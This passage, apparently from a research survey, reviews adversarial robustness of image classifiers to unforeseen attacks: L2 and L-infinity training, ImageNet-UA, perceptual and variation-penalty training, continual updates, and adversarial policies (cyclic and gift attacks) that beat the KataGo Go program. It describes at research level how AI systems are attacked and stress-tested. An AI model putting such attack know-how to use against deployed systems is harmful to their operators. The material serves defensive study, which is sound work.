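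The shapes of the two norm balls suggest why L2 training does better. Each image has 150,528 values, so an L2 budget of 2,400 can change every value by about 6. The L2 ball therefore contains the L-infinity ball of size 6, and the L2-trained network's L-infinity score falls between those of the networks trained at L-infinity sizes 4 and 8. The same budget also lets an attacker change 88 values from 0 to 255, which no L-infinity attack in the study could do. L2 training thus covers both small changes to every value and large changes to a few. This explanation is an inference from the geometry, and the study did not test it separately.

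Another possible explanation is that training with a large L-infinity budget teaches a network defenses that work only against L-infinity noise, like the threshold filters that Tramèr and Boneh found in MNIST networks. Their impossibility theorems are a less likely explanation, since those theorems concern attacks that make the classes indistinguishable.

A newer account looks at the regions of image space that a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs that it places in that class with more than 90 percent confidence. To sample this set for cats, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90 percent sure that it sees a cat. They then estimate the set's dimension with the participation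 ratio,

d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where λ₁ to λ_D measure how much the samples vary in each of D independent directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d equals k.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, of about 10. Samples from the region that an ordinarily trained network assigns to one class have a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and most look like noise to people. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost every picture, so a small change can move a picture of a dog into the cat region. In a simplified ellipsoid model, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that the average squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension grows from very low to full.

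Among the 18 networks they then measured, those with higher robust accuracy against L-infinity noise had class regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust. This could explain why moderate training transfers. If training removes whole directions from the regions of wrong classes, those regions end up farther from each picture, which should also help against other small changes.

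However, the account does not explain the decline. Salvatore and colleagues measured robustness only against L-infinity noise of 8/255. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, robustness to L-infinity noise rose while robustness to other attacks fell, so a single dimension cannot track both. Distance in pixel values also measures warps poorly, as it does shifted edges. The 18 networks also differ in architecture and training data, so the correlation does not show that lower dimension causes robustness. Measuring the class regions of networks that differ only in their training budget would test the idea more directly.

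### The enlarged ImageNet-UA

The networks tested in 2019 are now old. In 2023, Max Kaufmann and others joined Kang and colleagues in rebuilding ImageNet-UA with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 19 attacks, eight of which form the core test. The core test keeps JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor, and adds wood-grain rings, horizontal glitches, coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope") and uneven pixelation. Fog moved to the supplementary set. Designers may not train on any of the eight core attacks. The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy over those eight at one medium size, so it is not comparable with the older UAR.

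People can still recognise most of the attacked pictures. In a multiple-choice test on a subset of the classes, human raters labelled 91.2 percent of them correctly, compared with 95.4 percent of the unaltered pictures. Raters did worst on pictures altered with glitches, labelling 80.2 percent correctly.

For ResNet-50, the results in percent were:

| Attack | Ordinary training | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 5 |
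|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixelation | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Average (UA2) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

Kang and colleagues again recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but the case for it is weaker than the averages suggest. Its whole advantage in this table comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L-infinity network averages 10.4 percent and the L2 network 10.2. On CIFAR-10, L2 training led by about 4 points with the ordinary training set, but the lead disappeared when the networks trained on a set 1,000 times larger, made up of artificial images. Transfer also varied widely between attacks, and neither kind of training helped much against the kaleidoscope and Gabor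 attacks.

On the new benchmark, UA2 rose from 6.4 to 7.9 to 10.0 percent as the L-infinity training budget increased from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255, so transfer did not fall over this range. However, 8/255 was the largest budget tested, and in the 2019 experiment the mean score was still almost at its peak at that budget.

Networks can also become more robust to unforeseen attacks without adversarial training. In 2019, Kang and colleagues found that AugMix, which blends random alterations of each training picture, raised the mean UAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy. On the enlarged benchmark, ConvNeXt-V2, a large modern network, reached a UA2 of 19.2 percent after ordinary training, although its accuracy under L-infinity noise was zero. Combining adversarial training with these other methods worked better still. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity-trained network improved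 from 41.4 to 47.4 percent with the addition of PixMix, which also alters training pictures without searching for the worst case. A method that learns what noise to add in order to resist several norms at once reached 51.1 percent, compared with 39.8 for the better of two networks each trained on a single norm.

The highest UA2 that Kang and colleagues report for full ImageNet is 27.7 percent, from DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabelled images. That figure is probably too high. DINOv2's accuracy under PGD with L-infinity noise fell only from 16.7 percent at a budget of 2/255 to 14.4 percent at 8/255, a typical sign of gradient masking. Stronger attacks from the AutoAttack set reduced its accuracy to zero at every budget. The eight core attacks also use PGD, so they may have missed errors in the same way. The next best network in the main results, a vision transformer trained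 on L-infinity noise of 4/255, scored 25.8 percent and was 57.1 percent accurate under that noise. Even if these scores are accurate, the best classifiers fail on nearly three quarters of the attacked pictures, most of which people can recognise.

### Predicting robustness to unseen attacks

Most researchers still compare defences on the attack used in training. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with separate rankings for L-infinity and L2 noise. According to *VanillaBench*, it remains the most widely used standard benchmark. Experiments are needed to determine whether a high rank there also means better protection against other attacks.

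In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 706 robust networks to examine how robustness to the training attack relates to robustness to unforeseen attacks. They tested CIFAR-10 networks trained on L-infinity noise of 8/255 against six unforeseen attacks: larger L-infinity noise, L2 noise, recolouring, a warping attack called StAdv, and PPGD and LPA, which both limit the visual difference from the original picture as measured by another network. They then fitted a straight line between robustness to the training attack and robustness to each of the others.

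The line fit well for noise of a different size or norm, with R², the share of the variation it accounts for, above 0.7. It also fit well for recolouring. But for StAdv and LPA, R² was close to zero, so a CIFAR-10 network's rank under L-infinity noise was almost useless for predicting its resistance to those two attacks. Transfer from warps to noise was also poor. A network trained on StAdv kept only 0.1 percent accuracy under L-infinity noise, a worse result than Kang and colleagues found for elastic training on ImageNet-100.

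Gains against the training attack have come with smaller gains against other attacks. Between a low-compute 2020 method and the top-ranked 2023 network, accuracy against L-infinity noise rose from 43.3 to 70.7 percent, while average accuracy against the six unforeseen attacks rose from 24.8 to 35.8 percent. By extending the fitted line, Li and colleagues predicted that a network with perfect robustness to its training attack would average 52 percent against unforeseen attacks after L-infinity training on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and 35 percent after L2 training on CIFAR-10. These predictions depend on the trend staying linear, and they average over attacks that differ widely. Making networks larger mostly improved robustness to the training attack.

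Some networks do much better than the line predicts. One that blends the outputs of an ordinary and a robust classifier scored 69.5 percent against the training attack and averaged 46.7 percent against the unforeseen ones. A 2020 method called hypersphere embedding, which compares features by direction and ignores their length, scored 53.8 and 46.2 percent on the same two measures. It ranked 70th against L-infinity noise but third once Li and colleagues counted unforeseen attacks and changes in the type of picture. Because the recolouring, warping and perceptual attacks rely on a gradient search, masked gradients could explain part of these networks' advantage. The highest average in the study, 47.8 percent, came from a network trained with a perceptual distance and a penalty on feature variation, though it scored only 29.4 percent against L-infinity noise.

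These correlations compare methods at a fixed budget, because the CIFAR-10 networks in OODRobustBench were trained for the usual budgets. They do not test whether transfer falls at high budgets, so the evidence for that decline still comes mainly from the 2019 experiments, which used one architecture. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) varies the strength of its test attacks, using nine types at 20 strengths each, and ranks defences by average and worst-case results. Repeating the 2019 experiments on modern networks would also require varying the strength of the training attack, well beyond 8/255.

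## Training against a broader set: perceptual distance and feature variation

Some researchers have tried to replace the list of training attacks with a broader description, such as every change too small for a person to notice. Others penalise a network when its internal features change too much under attack, or plan to retrain it whenever a new attack appears.

### A distance based on a network's features

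Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, set out to train against all imperceptible changes. No formula gives the difference people see between two pictures, so they approximated it with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares how the internal layers of an image classifier respond to the two pictures.

Each layer divides the picture into a grid of w × h positions and computes a list of numbers, its activations, at every position. LPIPS rescales each list to length 1, divides it by √(wh) so that layers with finer grids don't dominate, and joins the lists from several layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance between two pictures is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their vectors:

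d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖

Laidlaw and colleagues mostly took the activations from AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The distance uses five of its layers, whose activations are never negative. Two vectors of length 1 with no negative entries are at most √2 apart, so across the five layers d cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. They trained with bounds on d between 0.4 and 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS against human judgement by showing people an original picture and an altered one for a second each and asking whether the two were the same. Over seven attacks at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. L2 distance correlated less strongly. These correlations compare averages for whole attacks, so they provide little evidence of how well LPIPS ranks individual pictures.

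### Perceptual adversarial training

The training objective is the one that Mądry and colleagues used, with S(x) now containing every picture within LPIPS distance ε of x. The search is harder than in a norm ball, because pulling a picture back inside an LPIPS ball takes a calculation of its own. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, or LPA, replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It looks for the picture x′ that maximises

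margin(x′) − λ max(0, d(x′, x) − ε)

where the margin is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the right one. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows steadily outside it. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever a round of the search ends outside the ball. After five rounds, it projects any picture that is still outside back in.

That is too slow to repeat for every training picture, so training uses a shorter version, Fast-LPA, which makes one pass while λ rises from 1 to 10. It omits the projection, so some perturbed pictures end up outside the ball. The network trains on the perturbed pictures, but the attack skips any picture the network already misclassifies. The distance can be computed with AlexNet or with the network being trained. In the second case, which Laidlaw and colleagues call self-bounded, the perturbation set changes as the network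 learns.

The table gives their results, in percent, for 50-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The warping attack is StAdv, and the union covers the four attacks listed before it.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Warp | Recolouring | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
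| All four attacks, max scheme | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Perceptual training used none of the four attacks, yet it matched or beat training on all of them and took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, with a JPEG attack added to the union, the self-bounded network scored 32.5 percent, compared with 12.3 percent after L2 training and 0.5 percent after L-infinity training. However, perceptual training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures and, on CIFAR-10, gave much lower accuracy against L-infinity noise than training on that noise does.

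### Coverage or transfer?

Laidlaw and colleagues presented these results as generalisation to unforeseen attacks. In 2022, Dai and colleagues objected that the LPIPS attack was the strongest of those tested and that the perturbations it allows include a large part of those allowed by the other attacks. If so, the source threat model already included most of the test perturbations, and the results reflect coverage more than transfer.

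Measurements in the original paper support the objection. On CIFAR-10, the test alterations had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, just beyond the training bound of 1, and the training alterations, which Fast-LPA generates, can also overshoot that bound. A typical test alteration was therefore about as far from its original as the training alterations were. If this explains the result, training with a smaller bound should remove most of the robustness. The next table combines networks from Laidlaw and colleagues with one that Dai and colleagues report at a bound of 0.5. All were trained with AlexNet distances.

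| Training bound | Unaltered | L-infinity | Warp | Union of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 80.0 | 35.5 | 33.2 | 16.7 |
| 1.0 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 27.8 |

At a bound of 0.5, perceptual training does worse against the union than L2 training, which scored 4.0 percent. So a perceptual distance is not enough by itself, and the set of perturbations used in training must also extend about as far as the attacks. Accuracy against the union also fell, from 21.9 to 5.8 percent, when Laidlaw and colleagues added the missing projection step to self-bounded training, which kept the training images inside the declared ball.

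A wider set also explains why perceptual training beat networks trained on warps or recolouring alone. Those networks had trained at the same budget used in the test. When their training budget was doubled, the warp-trained network reached 76.1 percent against warps at the test budget, compared with 64.5 percent for perceptual training, and the recolouring-trained network reached 81.2 percent.

This is coverage only in a loose sense, because the formal inequality guarantees very little. It bounds the risk under the test attacks by the risk under the whole LPIPS set, which is high. LPA at half the training bound leaves the AlexNet-trained network with 9.8 percent accuracy. Even if the LPIPS set contained every warp and every noise pattern, the inequality would guarantee no more than 9.8 percent accuracy against them. The network does better than that because the test attacks do not search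 for the worst picture in the LPIPS set.

The LPIPS ball also leaves out some changes that people don't notice. LPIPS relies on a neural network, which an attacker can fool like any other. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for L-infinity changes of at most 0.05 (about 13/255) that maximize the LPIPS distance. For nearly every ImageNet-100 test picture, they found one with a distance above 0.5, so an LPIPS ball of that size leaves out parts of a fairly small norm ball. They then trained the distance itself against such attacks and used the hardened version to limit a new attack on the perceptually trained CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy fell to between 0 and 4.3 percent. However, the hardened distance gives smaller values to the same noise, so a bound of 0.5 may allow larger changes than before, which could explain part of the drop. *Adversarially Robust CLIP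 Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes the same weakness in DreamSim, a newer perceptual distance, and builds more robust distances from adversarially trained image models.

Defences look weaker when tested against a wider set of attacks. *MultiRobustBench* scores a defence on each attack by expressing its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of an 18-layer network trained on that attack. Perceptual training scored 3.04 on its worst attack, which was still second among 16 defences. All 16 did worse than random guessing in the worst case. Elastic warps were the hardest attacks overall. In a separate experiment, longer perceptual training raised the worst score for every type of attack except elastic warps, where the score fell.

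There is some evidence that perceptual training transfers to random corruptions. On a standard set that includes blur and bad weather, Laidlaw and colleagues found that perceptually trained models lost slightly less accuracy than L2-trained ones. But random distortions are far easier to withstand than optimised ones, as Kang and colleagues found with snow and fog.

### A bound based on feature variation

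Dai and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, asking what property of a network would keep its risk from rising when the attacker goes beyond the source set. They split the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a final part g, which turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of h under a threat model N is the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of a picture, averaged over pictures:

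V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

Suppose that g never changes its output by more than σ times the change in the features, and that the loss never changes by more than ρ times the change in the output. If the target set T contains the source set S, then

R_T(f) − R_S(f) ≤ ρ σ V(h, T)

The bound holds because the worst picture under S and the worst picture under T both lie in T(x), so their features differ by at most the maximum in the definition. The final part of the network can magnify that difference by at most a factor of σ, and the loss can magnify the result by at most a factor of ρ. With ρ = σ = 1 and a variation of 0.2, the new attacks can raise the average loss by at most 0.2.

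The designer cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s, which converts variation under the source into a limit on variation under the target:

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h that training could produce

The function s must also be increasing, and s(v) must approach 0 as v does. Reducing how much the features vary across S therefore lowers the limit on how much they can vary across T, even though the designer has never seen T.

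Such a function exists for some pairs of threat models. If h is linear and T is an L2 ball with twice the radius of S, every feature can move twice as far under T, so s(v) = 2v. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear s also exists for linear extractors when T combines balls in different norms, provided the extractors don't stretch some directions far more than others.

For other pairs, no such function can exist. Suppose an input has two numbers, and S lets the attacker change only the first while T lets the attacker change both. The extractor h(x) = 100x₂ has zero variation under S. If the second number can move by 0.1 either way, the variation under T is 20. No function with s(0) = 0 can map 0 to 20. The control loop with the large off-diagonal entry failed for a similar reason, since errors of the assumed structure never reached the sensitive path.

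The designer can't verify the assumption for a neural network and an unknown attacker, because it concerns every network that training could produce and depends on the target threat model T. For each source, Dai and colleagues measured source and target variation in 315 saved versions of an 18-layer network, and found that a straight line with a small slope lay above all the points. Every target in that test was a norm ball or a union of two, so the result provides no evidence about warps. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that they do not know whether an expansion function exists for neural networks, even between norm balls.

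### Gains and costs of penalising variation

The bound suggests adding the source variation to the training loss as a penalty:

average over training pictures of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(f(x′), y) + λ max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖ ]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the second maximum, the method runs PGD on two copies of the image at once and pushes their features apart. In the main experiments, h was the whole network, so the features were the class scores.

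The table shows accuracy in percent before and after adding the penalty to L-infinity training at 8/255. In the last column, the attacker can choose among L-infinity noise at 8/255, larger L-infinity noise, L2 noise, warps and recolouring. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data and network | Unaltered | Source noise | Source noise or warp | All five |
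|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 82.8 → 72.9 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 4.4 → 18.6 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, wide 28 layers | 85.9 → 72.7 | 49.9 → 49.9 | 2.3 → 25.3 | 1.1 → 14.7 |
| ImageNette, 18 layers | 80.6 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 34.3 → 42.4 | 25.7 → 31.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 54.9 → 49.0 | 22.7 → 25.0 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 2.4 → 3.5 |

The gains against warps are better evidence of transfer than the perceptual results, because a warp usually falls far outside an 8/255 ball. But on CIFAR-10, the networks lost 10 to 13 points of accuracy on unaltered images. L2 training had a better tradeoff. With the penalty, an 18-layer network trained on L2 noise lost 3.3 points on unaltered images, and its accuracy when the attacker could add warps rose from 0.8 to 34.4 percent.

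Dai and colleagues also combined the penalty with perceptual training, and highlighted the gain against LPIPS-based attacks. Accuracy under LPA rose from 9.8 to 30.8 percent, and accuracy on unaltered images did not fall (71.6 percent before, 72.5 after). But the network was trained at an AlexNet distance of 1 and tested against LPA at 0.5, so the source threat model fully covered the attack. The gain therefore shows better training within a known set. Against the union of noise, warps and recolouring, accuracy rose only from 27.8 to 28.8 percent.

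With training at the smaller bound of 0.5, the penalty raised accuracy against the union from 2.1 to 24.9 percent and against warps from 5.8 to 44.9 percent. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 86.6 to 85.1 percent, while accuracy against L-infinity noise fell by 7.4 points. The network gained most of the robustness of training at the larger bound and kept far more of its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Masked gradients could account for part of these gains, since the penalty flattens the network's scores.

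The advantage nearly disappears on the broader test in *MultiRobustBench*, where perceptual training with the penalty ranked first on worst-case score, but with 3.30 against 3.04 without the penalty. Its top average in Li and colleagues' comparison may partly reflect overlap between training and testing, since two of the six "unforeseen" attacks there search within LPIPS distance, which perceptual training also uses.

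### One network for many budgets

A designer may train against the right kind of alteration but misjudge its size. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate CIFAR-10 networks at L-infinity budgets from 0 to 8/255 and tested each network at every budget. At nearly every test budget, the network trained at that budget did best. Training at 8/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 11 points compared with ordinary training, while the network trained at 1/255 was only 20.5 percent accurate at 8/255.

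Their alternative is a single network that takes the budget ε as a second input. A small added network turns ε into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's features F(x):

(1 + Γ(ε)) ⊙ F(x) + B(ε)

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature has its own multiplier. During training, each example gets a randomly chosen budget, and the network learns to answer correctly with that budget as an input. The additions increase the number of parameters by 4.6 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent for 18-layer networks under a 20-step PGD attack.

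| Training | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 69.8 |
| Random budgets, ordinary network | 87.6 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 67.0 | 39.2 | 71.2 |
| Conditional network, given the true budget | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 | 74.7 |
| Conditional network, always given 8/255 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 45.2 | 73.1 |

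The third row assumes that the defender knows the attacker's budget, which is rarely the case. Hou and Liu acknowledge this and leave estimating an unknown budget to future work. The last row is the realistic one, and it still beats fixed training at 8/255 on every test budget. The method did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. There, the wide 28-layer network scored 21.8 percent at 8/255 even when given the true budget, compared with 39.6 percent for fixed training at 8/255.

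Hou and Liu also tested budgets that training had skipped, such as 5/255 and 7/255, and the conditional network again performed better. The method therefore reduces the performance lost by preparing for a stronger attacker than the one who arrives. But no test budget exceeded 8/255, the largest used in training, so the method has not been shown to protect a network against an attacker who exceeds that budget.

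### Updating the classifier as attacks appear

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, an essay on resilience against adversarial examples, argued that no single classifier is likely to withstand every future attack. They cited the 3.30 figure from *MultiRobustBench* as evidence, but treated it as a percentage accuracy when it is a ratio to specially trained networks. They proposed judging a defence partly by how quickly it recovers. They defined a resilient defence as one that keeps its error below a set limit on unaltered inputs and known attacks. A new attack may raise the error to a second, higher limit, but the defender must bring it back below the first within a set time.

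In the simpler version of this problem, the defender learns exactly how each new attack works, perhaps from a published paper, and can apply it to the original training images. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani et al., 2025) introduced the first defence designed for this setting. It trains a network on one attack, then fine-tunes it for ten passes through the data whenever another appears.

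Plain fine-tuning on a new attack makes a network less robust to the attacks it was trained on earlier. A CIFAR-10 network trained on L2 noise had 69.7 percent accuracy against that noise, which fell to 45.5 percent after fine-tuning on warps alone. Fine-tuning next on L-infinity noise lowered its accuracy against warps from 54.5 to 11.2 percent.

To limit this, the method penalises the greatest distance between the class scores of a picture and those of its altered versions. The penalty resembles the earlier one but measures from the unaltered picture, and so does the bound behind it. For any two attacks with perturbation sets C₁ and C₂,

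R₁(f) − R₂(f) ≤ M × average of [ max over C₁(x) of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ + max over C₂(x) of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ] + D

Here f(x) is the class scores, M limits how fast the loss can change with those scores, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of pictures grows. Neither set has to contain the other, so the bound applies to an attacker who switches from noise to warps. The bound still includes the distance under the second attack, which a defender cannot measure before that attack appears.

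With the penalty, fine-tuning on warps alone lowered accuracy against L2 noise by 7.6 points instead of 24. The next table gives results for a network that also trained on earlier attacks during each update, using a sampling method adapted from Croce and Hein. Figures are percentages, and the last column covers all four attacks, including those still unknown at that stage.

| Stage | Unaltered | L2 | Warp | L-infinity | Recolouring | Union |
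|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on L2 noise | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| Updated for warps | 86.0 | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 15.3 |
| Updated for L-infinity noise | 86.6 | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 72.2 | 35.5 |
| Updated for recolouring | 87.6 | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |

Before the first update, the penalised L2 network already had 31.3 percent accuracy against the union, compared with 1.2 percent without the penalty. Three updates added less than four points. The update for warps temporarily halved accuracy against the union because the network lost much of its resistance to L-infinity noise. Training against one attack can therefore make a network more vulnerable to another that nobody has thought to test.

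The penalty matters less once all the attacks are known. Fine-tuning with Tramèr and Boneh's max scheme and no penalty reached 36.0 percent after almost the same total training time, about 27 hours. Retraining from scratch on all four attacks reached 37.4 percent in 61 hours. The penalised network did better while attacks were still unknown, and each of its updates took about three hours, compared with four to eight and a half for the max scheme. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, retraining from scratch worked better than fine-tuning.

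Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also tested how much protection a network has before any update, using twelve attacks that included the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA. Networks trained on a single norm without a penalty had an accuracy of 0.1 or 1.3 percent when the attacker could choose among all twelve. Penalties raised this to between 4 and 8 percent. The best result, 8.4 percent, came from a variant that takes little compute and measures how much random noise changes the network's output scores, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 7.5 points. The same variant often made results worse when used during fine-tuning.

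In all these experiments, the defender has the attack's algorithm. Dai, Xiang and colleagues describe a harder problem, in which the defender sees only the altered inputs that arrive, usually few of them, without correct labels or the original pictures. An attacker who knows that the classifier learns from incoming data can also send inputs chosen to corrupt the classifier. The classifier then shares a weakness with the adaptive controllers that Rohrs and colleagues studied, which also kept learning while in use.

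## Go programs trained against a known exploit

Since December 2022, David Wu has retrained KataGo, his open-source Go program, on positions from attacks that had beaten it. This stopped the known attacks, but researchers then trained new ones that beat the updated program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) measured how well this defence and two others worked.

Go avoids one difficulty of image classification, because a perfect player would have no weakness for any opponent to exploit. Robustness therefore need not conflict with ordinary skill. In Tramèr and Boneh's two-feature model, by contrast, no classifier could resist both attacks. Attackers in Go are also limited to placing a stone or passing.

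### Go, KataGo and adversarial policies

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

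KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out these moves and the replies to them, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Visits measure the amount of search before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself and training the network to predict the moves that the search ranked highest. Tseng and colleagues estimate that its December 2023 network is already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

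An adversarial policy is a program trained to beat one opponent, the victim, whether or not it can beat any others. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained such programs against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. They began with random play and trained against gradually stronger opponents.

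The first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early, while a few enemy stones remained in its territory. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for the territory containing those stones. This adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass. They then trained another adversary against the patched program, which learned the cyclic attack.

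In a cyclic attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones. KataGo's stones form a closed ring around the group, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the group inside it, but it does not detect the danger in time, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

The cyclic adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo's strongest network of mid-2022 at 4,096 visits, and 72 percent at 10 million visits. It otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs. Human experts learned to carry out the attack, which also worked against other strong Go programs.

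### Training on positions from the known attack

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. He added other cyclic positions as online players found them, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained networks defended well against the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against the May 2023 network, and it then beat the network in 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

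Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had been trained this way for a year, in two ways. For the first, they continued training the adversary from May 2023. It learned another version of the cyclic attack and won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. Training the adversary, including the earlier versions it was built from, took 13 percent as much computation as training the network it attacked.

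Training for the second attack started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings, to encourage exploration. This adversary found a new kind of attack, the gift attack, and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. Training it took 6 percent of the computation used to train the network.

The gift attack exploits the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but the rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the adversary's stones that would otherwise have been lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

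The adversary searched slightly more than KataGo in these games, using 600 visits per move against 512. This does not explain its wins, because three adversaries, including this one, still won between 55 and 91 percent of games when Tseng and colleagues reduced them to 64 visits and kept KataGo at 512. Giving KataGo more search weakened the gift attack far more than it weakened the best cyclic attacks.

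In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then tested the May 2024 network against the two old adversaries and trained a third adversary against it. The third adversary makes a larger, oblong ring. The table gives the adversaries' win rates in percent.

| Adversary | KataGo's visits | Against December 2023 network | Against May 2024 network |
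|---|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | 512 | 91 | 0 |
| Cyclic attack trained against the December network | 4,096 | 65 | 3 |
| Larger cyclic attack trained against the May network | 65,536 | 35 | 56 |

The update almost eliminated the two attacks whose positions it included, but the larger-ring attack won 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits and 75 percent at 4,096. Training this attack, including the training inherited from earlier adversaries, took 9 percent of the computation spent on the May network. The new training took 0.7 percent, equivalent to 293 days on one V100 graphics chip.

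The last row also shows that this weakness existed before the update. The adversary using the larger ring beat the December network in about a third of games, although it had never trained against that network. The weakness to the gift attack also seems to predate the update, since Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged its positions too.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Tseng and colleagues next automated the cycle, much as developers of chat models do with repeated red teaming. They started from the mid-2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they trained the network against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network. While training, the network played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

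Each new network soon won more than 95 percent of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against, and it generally also beat the earlier adversaries. Over nine rounds, training the networks took 282 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 for the adversaries.

In testing, the final network played the adversary from the ninth round, which it had not trained against, and two adversaries trained separately. One started from the early version of the cyclic adversary, which did not yet use rings, and the other from the finished version. Win rates are in percent, and a dash marks a combination the main results leave out.

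| Adversary | Computation, as a share of the network's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | 26 | – | 59 | 42 |
| Separate, from the early version | 5 | 81 | 4 | – |
| Separate, from the cyclic adversary | 9 | 91 | 5 | – |

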